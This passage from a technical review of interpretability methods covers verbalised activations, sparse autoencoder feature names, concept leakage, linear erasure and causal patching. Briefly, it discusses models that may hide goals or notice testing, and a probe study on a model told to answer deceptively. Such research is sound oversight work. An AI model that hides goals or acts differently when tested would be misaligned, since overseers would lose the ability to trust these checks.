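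Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who created NLAs, don't treat reconstruction as proof. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its planned rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept such checks and want more of them, with untested explanations marked as hypotheses. But they object that the checks are hardest to do where they matter most, because nobody can look up whether a model believed it was being tested or was hiding a goal.

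### Information that leaves the mean unchanged

Lek and colleagues found a second problem with the objective, one that remains even if the reconstructor is perfect. For an activation H and a prediction u, both of length 1,

‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 H·u

Given a description, the reconstructor does best by pointing u towards μ, the average of all the activations that the description fits. The expected error is then 2 − 2‖μ‖.

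Suppose H is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. These directions average to zero, so the expected error is 2. The description "horizontal" gives 1 bit of information by leaving only east and west, but those also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The objective therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for this true and useful description, or favour it over a guess at one of the two directions. The problem concerns partial information, since the correct full direction, such as "east", would reduce the error to 0.

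Lek and colleagues replace the objective with denoising. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies midway between north and east, "horizontal" rules out north and the reconstructor can recover east. Averaged over many noise levels, the reward for "horizontal" is about 1 bit, the amount of information the word carries.

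| Model | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions are about as useful as before and less often wrong, but most claims still fail the check. Flow-NLA rewards whatever helps predict the activation, which can include false claims. In a short final phase of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since vague claims are less likely to be false.

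### Training the model to be decodable

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, questions whether improving the reader is enough. He took a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time in its descriptions with a false one, and measured whether reconstruction got worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but the score depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. Paraphrasing left the score largely intact and masking the content words destroyed it, which suggests that it came mostly from the general theme. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

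Dingeto attributes the result largely to specific facts missing from the activation, since probes recovered them poorly. Exact prompt inversion suggests the weaker conclusion that the facts are present, but in a form these decoders can't use.

If activations are hard to reconstruct, one might train the target model itself to make them easier to rebuild. Dingeto tried this on small models. Their language modelling didn't suffer, but probes could no longer recover facts that they had recovered before, even after retraining. The easiest way for training to reduce the reconstruction error was to remove from the activations whatever the reconstructor had missed, so the score improved because the activations held less information.

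His alternative, RECAP, adds linear probes to the target model during training and rewards the model when the probes can predict chosen facts from its activations. The targets come from the text rather than the model's own reconstruction, so discarding content no longer helps. In a toy setting, new NLAs trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, 44 to 46% of the words that a new verbaliser reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. The increase in the model's prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero.

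A new probe on the same activations did better than the verbaliser. When it found the same share of the words that were present, about 80% of its reports were correct, so the description was still losing information that the activation held. Dingeto therefore suggests checking descriptions against a probe. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP.

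RECAP loses the main advantage of reconstruction because someone has to choose the facts in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe was no better at catching false claims than on an ordinary model. The chosen facts also become harder to read within a few hundred steps of further training unless the extra probes stay in place. The model may not use these facts at all, since its behaviour barely changed when Dingeto replaced the part of the activation that held them.

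## Interpretable features and concept leakage

A written description covers a whole activation at once. Researchers can also try to name each number in a code separately, for example by labeling feature 12,274 "mentions of living rooms". If every number at a bottleneck had a correct name, anyone could read the list to see what the bottleneck kept. But whether people can name a code's features is not a reliable sign of whether the code has kept the meaning of its input.

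### How researchers score a name

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them and then test the descriptions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a description. It then gets 20 new examples, 10 that activate the neuron and 10 that don't, and has to tell them apart using only the description. The score is its average accuracy over 100 randomly chosen neurons, and guessing would give about 0.5.

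A name can score well even when it is too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to sarcastic praise, and the language model describes it as "praise". All ten active examples fit the description. If only one of the ten silent examples contains sincere praise, the score is 19 out of 20, or 0.95. Someone who trusted the name would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects praise in general.

### Features from an untrained network

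A good name for a feature also doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They scored 100 features per autoencoder with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges from a feature's description whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

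In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word never had the same vector twice, and scores fell to near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored clearly higher than the randomised ones.

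This is probably because many features respond to a single word. Random weights scramble a word's vector but usually leave it distinct from the vectors of other words, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that responds only to "football", which is easy to name. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomised models. The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference between their features.

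The names of the random network's features may be accurate, because word identity is present in the network's activations. That is also why Hewitt and Liang's probes did so well on an untrained network. To show that training produced a feature, a researcher needs a random-weight version of the network as a baseline, and Heap and colleagues recommend running it routinely.

### Useful information without a name

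The opposite mistake is to discard features that nobody can name. In the three-bit example, the first entry of the scrambled code gives the topic, so the name "about politics" fits it perfectly and would score 1.0. The second entry is 1 for positive messages about sport and negative messages about politics. If the language model named it "positive messages about sport", that name would correctly cover half the active examples and exclude all the inactive ones, for a score of 0.75. A researcher who kept only the better-scoring entry would lose all the information about sentiment, because recovering it requires both entries.

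Real networks also work well when nobody can name what their individual neurons represent. *Sparse Transformer* describes a language model with only a few neurons active at a time, whose neurons scored 0.866. The neurons of an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, not far above guessing. The dense model must carry roughly as much of the information needed to predict the next token, but its neurons don't each represent one nameable property.

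Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover nameable properties from tangled activations. If they do, a probe trained on their features should have an advantage when labelled examples are scarce, because it only has to pick out a few relevant features instead of learning a direction from scratch. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them.

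Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing among several methods. For each dataset, they tried five kinds of ordinary probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. They then added the autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the chosen probe did any better on test data.

With plenty of clean data, the autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. On average, it did not help with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, it did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example by being in another language. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

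Feature names were useful for finding faults in a probe. One probe detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was tested on text in another language. It used eight features, including one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the feature for living rooms, the probe did slightly better on the new language. On another dataset, they concluded that the task needed all eight features.

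On average, the autoencoder features did not make the information in the activation easier to use. Probes on 128 features beat probes on 16, so the relevant information was not concentrated in a handful of named features. These were the standard public autoencoders of 2024, and better ones may narrow the gap.

### Fixing the names in advance

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search for names by choosing them before training. One part of the network, the concept encoder, computes one unit for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill". A second part, often a single linear layer, predicts the label, here the species of bird, from those units alone. Joint training minimises

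loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

where the concept loss penalises units that fail to predict their own concepts and λ sets how much this matters. A soft model passes each unit on as a number, such as a probability of 0.83. A hard model trains the two parts separately and rounds each unit to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it. A user who notices a wrong concept can overwrite it and get a new prediction, which is much of the appeal in medicine.

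Leakage occurs when a unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy data by way of concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. Training may cause the tumour-grade unit to carry evidence of spread as well. The unit still predicts the grade correctly, but a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly overwrite that evidence too.

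Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss trains each unit Z_j to predict its concept C_j, which makes the unit sufficient for the concept, but nothing in the loss makes it minimal. The packed code 4a + 2b + c is an extreme example. It predicts topic perfectly, since every message about politics scores 4 or more and every message about sport scores 3 or less, but it also carries the sentiment and the length, so it encodes the entire input.

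Their remedy is to add a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that the unit carries about the input beyond its concept. For the packed code this is 2 bits. It can be written as

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = min over q of E[ D( p(z_j|x) ‖ q(z_j|c_j) ) ]

where q predicts the unit's value from the concept alone and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty is zero when knowing the concept is enough to predict the unit as well as the whole input does. Almudévar and colleagues add a little random noise to each unit and, for a yes-or-no concept, set the prediction at +3 for yes and −3 for no. The penalty then amounts to the squared distance between the unit and its target, so all messages about politics are pushed towards the same number.

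Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by training one classifier to predict an unlisted property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the units together. The table covers only the unlisted properties they treated as relevant to the label, and gives the share of uncertainty about those properties that adding the units removed.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strong penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary model | Label accuracy, strong penalty |
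|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but label accuracy collapsed on the first two datasets. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts listed for those datasets are weak predictors of the label, so the ordinary model's near-perfect label accuracy must have come mostly from leaked information. Someone inspecting that model would have seen near-perfect predictions of both concepts and labels, and might reasonably have inferred that the concepts explained the labels.

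On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little. The leakage figure also covers only the properties that the researchers tested, which on Shapes3D were the colours of the floor and the wall. With a weak penalty on that dataset, the figure fell to 2.5% while label accuracy stayed at 100%, so the units must still have carried the label, which the figure did not cover.

### Scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage into the label directly. Let c_i be the true concept, ĉ_i the unit's value and y the label. The concepts-task leakage score is

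CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

It is the share of the label's entropy that the unit accounts for, minus the share that the true concept accounts for. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

Averaging each score over the concepts gives one figure for the whole model.

In the three-bit example, suppose the label is sentiment and the only listed concepts are topic and length, which are unrelated to sentiment. A soft model could still produce the following scores for the concept "about politics".

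| Message | Soft score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, negative | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sport, positive | 0.3 | 0 |
| Politics, negative | 0.7 | 1 |
| Politics, positive | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded score always matches the topic, so concept accuracy is 100%. The exact score also reveals the sentiment. The true topic carries 0 bits of information about the label and the unit carries 1 bit, so CTL = 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. Rounding the score would reduce CTL to 0.

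If the unit for length encodes sentiment in the same way, the two units share 1 bit even though topic and length are independent. Each unit has four equally likely values and therefore 2 bits of entropy, so ICL = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The units share information only because both encode the sentiment label, and neither encodes the other's concept. A positive ICL therefore doesn't necessarily mean that concepts are mixed together in the model.

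CTL counts information even when the label predictor cannot use it. As with the packed code, a linear predictor that saw only the topic unit could extract 0.07 of the 1 bit of information about sentiment.

Both scores can also miss leakage altogether. Suppose the topic unit is clean, and the length unit shifts slightly according to whether topic and sentiment differ. The length unit alone carries nothing about sentiment, and the two units share no information, so CTL and ICL are both 0. Together they still determine the sentiment exactly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that would catch this case because it considers all units at once:

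leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

They estimate the two terms with two classifiers, one given only the true concepts and one given the units as well. This is conditional probing with the true concepts as the baseline, and it has the same weakness. The estimate depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative. In synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, it usually changed in the right direction, most consistently with XGBoost. The measure must also be zero whenever the true concepts already determine the label, so it can't detect leakage in that case.

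Parisini and colleagues showed why accuracy cannot replace such scores. They trained two soft models, with different values of λ, on simple 3D scenes. Both models predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts. The other fell 67 percentage points short, so its label predictor had been relying on something other than the concepts. Across eight dataset settings, CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

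Leakage was higher when the concept loss had little weight, when a unit could hold more values than its concept needed, and when the label predictor was too simple for the task. Removing concepts from the list raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### The label-accuracy gap

Some researchers measure leakage by accuracy instead of mutual information. The simplest measure, which Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, is how far a model's label accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. They tested it on pictures of clothing with a deliberately short list of concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all counted as "tops", so the concepts alone could not distinguish them. The true concepts allowed at most 60% accuracy, but an ordinary soft model reached 91%, so about 31 percentage points came from leakage.

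When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts about seasons, predictions from the true concepts could reach 100% accuracy. The ordinary model reached 92%, so it did not exceed that limit and the gap was zero. This is weak evidence that the leakage had gone, because no model can exceed 100%, however much its units leak.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, avoid this problem with a four-step method that starts with the concepts that should be useless.

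1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the first ℓ predicted concepts, and another to predict it from the same ℓ true concepts.
3. Subtract the second classifier's F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) from the first's, and count a negative gap as zero.
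4. Average the gaps over every ℓ, and rescale the result so that the maximum is 1.

If a classifier can use the unit for "young" to predict that a celebrity is male, the unit probably encodes something besides youth. In an illustration by Debole and colleagues, the unit encodes the name of a basketball team printed in the photograph.

One study compared a model trained on human concept labels with four trained on labels from vision-language models, which are cheaper but make mistakes. The tasks were to spot a red pill-shaped object, predict a celebrity's gender and identify a bird.

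| Source of the concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA (faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Answers from LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP, used directly (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Similarity scores from CLIP, used for training (LF-CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Detections from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

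On CelebA, all five models predicted the label almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.95, although the four without human labels predicted the concepts poorly. Human labels did not prevent leakage either. On Shapes3D, the model with human labels predicted the concepts almost perfectly but still had a leakage score of 0.18.

A model can score low on leakage because it predicts the label poorly. VLG-CBM had the lowest leakage on Shapes3D, but its label predictions there were close to random, so its units had little information about the label to leak.

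*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for concept leakage that needs neither mutual information nor a ranking of concepts. In models that classify pictures of invented robots, the test rounds each concept score to yes or no and feeds the rounded values back in. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so a model that relied only on those answers should lose little accuracy. In models trained on automatically generated concepts, rounding lowered accuracy about as much as replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones. In one of these models, using the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

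### A defence of leakage

Most of this work treats leakage as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most concept bottleneck models would be too inaccurate to use without it. He starts from the premise that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A list without "scales" can't separate reptiles from other animals, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A bottleneck that holds only the listed concepts has to discard the label information they miss, I(Y; X | C).

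That quantity is also the measure of lossiness from the discussion of sufficiency, with the concept list in place of the representation. A concept bottleneck without leakage therefore loses task-relevant information by definition if its concept list is incomplete. On this view, leakage may be the meaning that the named concepts don't cover, and the collapse to 24.9% on MPI3D would then be the result of removing it.

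Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked part supplies the label information that the concepts lack, and the information about each listed concept stays in a part of the code that a user can overwrite separately. He adds a term to the training loss to encourage both, which penalises wrong labels when every listed concept has its true value.

The main example is a model that identifies birds from 22 listed concepts plus 500 unnamed units. It reached 73.3% label accuracy, while a model restricted to the 22 concepts reached 47.6%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared between two training runs of the restricted model. Without the extra term in the loss, the overlap was only 2.0. The leaky model, which has the unnamed units, thus seems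 to use the listed concepts much as the restricted model does, and to add other information to them.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unnamed units must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and nobody knows whether they encode beak shape or the background a species usually appears against. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem for neural networks in general. He also points out that the restricted model's explanations are no more complete, because its list has the same gaps.

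Some evidence suggests that unnamed units pick up distinctions missing from the concept list. Kalampalikis and colleagues gave their clothing model a separate channel for information outside the list, and switched it off at random during training so that the model would use the concepts where possible. Accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. The channel's activity varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which can't be identified from the listed concepts, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which can.

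Skirzyński and colleagues found a case where a model encoded a distinction missing from its concept list, but this did little to improve its predictions. The list left out some foot shapes, which 40% of the test robots had. The model represented each concept as a vector, which left plenty of room for leakage. A probe trained on robots with those shapes could recover the missing distinction between pointed and flat feet with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on the familiar shapes got between 30% and 90%. The label predictor had also seen only familiar feet, and even with every listed concept corrected, the model was no more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts.

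The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an extra unit for task-relevant information that the list leaves out, much like Espinosa Zarlenga's unnamed units. In the biopsy model, the tumour-grade unit would hold only the grade, and the extra unit would hold evidence of metastasis. A doctor still couldn't tell what the extra unit contained, but correcting the grade would no longer erase the evidence of metastasis.

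## Whether the model uses what the bottleneck carries

Suppose a network's bottleneck is the packed code, 4a + 2b + c, and its only task is to report the topic a. In binary, the code's digits are a, b and c, so the later layers need only the first digit, which is 1 when the code is 4 or more. A flexible probe can recover the sentiment b perfectly, but the network never uses it. Changing a short negative message about politics into a positive one moves the code from 4 to 6, and the output is still "politics".

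A score computed from the activations alone can't show whether the later layers use what the bottleneck carries, because the activations are the same whether those layers use one digit or all three. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation while the network runs and see how the output changes.

### Amnesic probing

An early method of this kind was to delete a property from a representation and see what the network could no longer do. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to the representation that feeds BERT's word-prediction layer, deleting each property in three steps.

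1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representation.
2. Project out the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it scores within one percentage point of always guessing the commonest answer.

Removing directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so a control run removed the same number of random directions. A second control gave the deleted property back to BERT as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss had come from the property rather than from other information deleted along with it.

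Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
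| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was only 0.09.

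Elazar and colleagues concluded that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the first row is weak evidence for that. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The 12-tag result is much stronger evidence, because the loss was 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions.

The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. When BERT could not see the word it had to predict, as in its training, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.3 to 0.4. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment did not change.

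### Linear erasure

Thirty-six directions is a lot to remove for a yes-or-no property. Belrose and colleagues replaced the repeated search with a formula in *LEACE* (2023). A linear classifier can do no better than ignoring the representation if the representation has zero covariance with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this means that both classes have the same average vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition linear guardedness and writes the edit as

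r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is its covariance matrix. Reading from the right, Σ^(+1/2) rescales the data so that every direction in which the data vary has variance 1. P selects the directions that correlate with the concept after this rescaling, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve zero covariance, this one changes the representation least. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes two related methods. SPLINCE also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, and RLACE trains a linear predictor against a projection chosen to make it fail.

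A more precise edit is possible when the researcher knows the concept's value Z for every input:

h′ = h − Σ_hZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

This edit subtracts the part of h that a linear regression on Z would predict. In the packed code, the negative messages have the values 0, 1, 4 and 5, and the positive ones 2, 3, 6 and 7. The averages are 2.5 and 4.5, so the edit adds 1 to every negative message and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both groups become 1, 2, 5 and 6, which removes the sentiment. Numbers of 4 or more still mean politics, so the network's answers stay right, as they should for a network that doesn't use sentiment.

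Ordinary LEACE would give the wrong result here because it must apply the same edit to every input. The code has only one direction to remove, so LEACE would change every message's code to 3.5. The network would then label everything "sport", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had relied on sentiment.

Linear erasure can also miss a property completely. Neither entry of the scrambled code covaries with sentiment, so LEACE would leave that code unchanged. Later layers that compare the two entries could still use sentiment.

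### Counting objects in images

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another instead of deleting information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The transformer has one vector for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from each kind of vector.

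One image contains shapes A and B, and a second contains only A. Since A is in both images, copying its vector from the first run into the second should not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, it changed the answer from 1 to 2. A's vector therefore carried some information about the total count, although probes predicted the count poorly from such vectors at that depth. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate on the same kind of vector, but copying it no longer affected the answer.

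The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes decoded the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding the count to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite a patch made there. The object vectors lose their influence once attention stops reading from them.

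The same patterns held in 20 pairs of images, though the weak probe scores in the middle layers are less certain than the patching results. Each probe learned to distinguish ten possible counts from 750 training images, with one 768-entry vector per image, so it may have had too few examples. The middle-layer vectors also carried the count imprecisely. Copying one vector from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

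### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same mismatch inside a single probe. The probe separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that the researchers had told to answer deceptively. If a sparse autoencoder's features have directions d_i and strengths f_i for an activation h, a probe with weights w gives a reading of approximately

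w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

They ranked the 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, |w · d_i|, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
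|---|---|---|
| Those contributing most to the probe's reading, counting strength as well as alignment | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Those high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Those best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Those with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed its reading more than three times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length and removing the shared ones only 5.7%, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why the shared features flipped more answers. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down.

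The title overstates the results. Selecting features by their alignment with the probe alone worked poorly, but when the selection also considered how strongly each feature was active, it produced the most effective set. That set had almost as much effect as removing the entire probe direction (18.1%). When features were ranked on half the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed, with effects of 12.2% and 8.5% respectively. These results all come from one layer of one model.

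### Keeping two directions out of 4,096

Ablation removes a subspace to test whether the network needs it. Retention keeps only the subspace to test whether it is enough. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, combined the two in minimal viable subspaces, a method for finding the smallest subspace that still supports a task.

At a chosen layer, let h be the activation, μ the average activation over unrelated text, and U a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The two interventions are

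retention: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

ablation: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Retention keeps k numbers for each token and sets everything else to the average. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply it at every token position and run the remaining layers normally. Unlike the variable-width transformers, this setup has no bypass, so the later layers receive no information about the prompt except those k numbers per token.

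They train U to minimise

L(U) = E[ KL( p(·|x) ‖ p_U(·|x) ) ]

where p is the intact model's distribution over the next token at the end of prompt x, p_U is the distribution under retention, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training doesn't use the correct answers, so the subspace learns to preserve whatever the model would have said, right or wrong. For ablation, they reuse the same U without further training.

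The model must judge whether one-step arguments are valid, answering 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. The arguments take four basic forms. In a typical item, the premises are that a desk is pink and that any cool desk would be pink, and the conclusion is that the desk is cool. The correct answer here is 2.

| Form | The stated fact concerns | It affirms or denies | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | the "if" part | affirms | yes |
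| Denying the antecedent | the "if" part | denies | no |
| Affirming the consequent | the "then" part | affirms | no |
| Modus tollens | the "then" part | denies | yes |

The rank needed to preserve performance generally fell with depth. Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of Gemma4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on three sets of unseen arguments was 97 to 99% with the model intact, 96 to 99% with only the subspace retained, and 50 to 51% with the subspace ablated, where guessing gives 50%. One set used sentence patterns that were absent from training, such as "the set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts", and another used invented words.

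The control tasks included factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, recalling words from a list, one-digit multiplication, and a version of the Stroop test in which the model names the ink colour of a printed colour word. Ablation left performance on these tasks largely intact and barely changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. Retention reduced performance on the control tasks to chance or below.

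The second result is weak evidence, because keeping only two of 4,096 directions would probably ruin most tasks, whichever two were kept. The evidence that the subspace is specific to logic comes mainly from ablating it, which ruined the logic task but not the others.

Reconstruction would have missed this subspace. From layer 6 onwards, a single coordinate in Qwen3-8B holds 99.98% of the variance around μ. Much of that variance is at the first token, as with the massive activations behind the compression valley. The successful late subspaces overlap with this coordinate no more than expected by chance, so they explain far less than 1% of the variance, yet they preserve the model's answers on the logic task.

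The same coordinate made training fail at layers 6 to 14 until Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed certain coordinates inside the retained subspace. At layer 6, fixing two of them reduced the divergence from about 0.67 to 0.0034 without raising the total rank. So a failed search is weak evidence that no small subspace exists, and any rank the method finds is an upper bound on the smallest rank that would work.

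### The reasoning or only the verdict

Each of these arguments is either valid or invalid, so the answer is a single bit. Once a network has computed that bit, one direction is enough to carry it, just as a linear probe for two classes needs only one direction. The subspace might therefore hold only the answer and none of the reasoning that produced it. Ablating the subspace would reduce accuracy to chance whether it held the answer or the reasoning.

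The timing fits this objection, at least for Qwen, where linear probes could decode validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the subspace. In Gemma, probes reached that level at layer 24, three layers after the subspace, so the model may still have been computing validity at the subspace's layer.

In the table of forms, an argument is valid when the fact affirms the "if" part or denies the "then" part, so validity depends on comparing two bits, as sentiment does in the scrambled code. A two-dimensional subspace could hold the two bits separately and leave the comparison to later layers, or it could hold the result. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's plot of the Qwen subspace, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments. This would be impossible if the subspace held only the two separate bits, so Qwen seems to have already compared them. A similar plot for Gemma shows clusters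 for the different argument forms, so its subspace holds more than whether an argument is valid, but later layers may not use the extra detail.

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested for a simpler version of the problem, in which the subspace is just the model's channel for printing "1" or "2". They asked the same two-choice MMLU questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. Without intervention, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two sets of labels. In the last layer they examined in Qwen, ablating the logic subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with the numbers but did not reduce it with the letters, so the subspace was an output channel in that layer. At layer 22, MMLU accuracy survived the ablation even with the labels 1 and 2, which rules out a general channel for those two digits at that layer.

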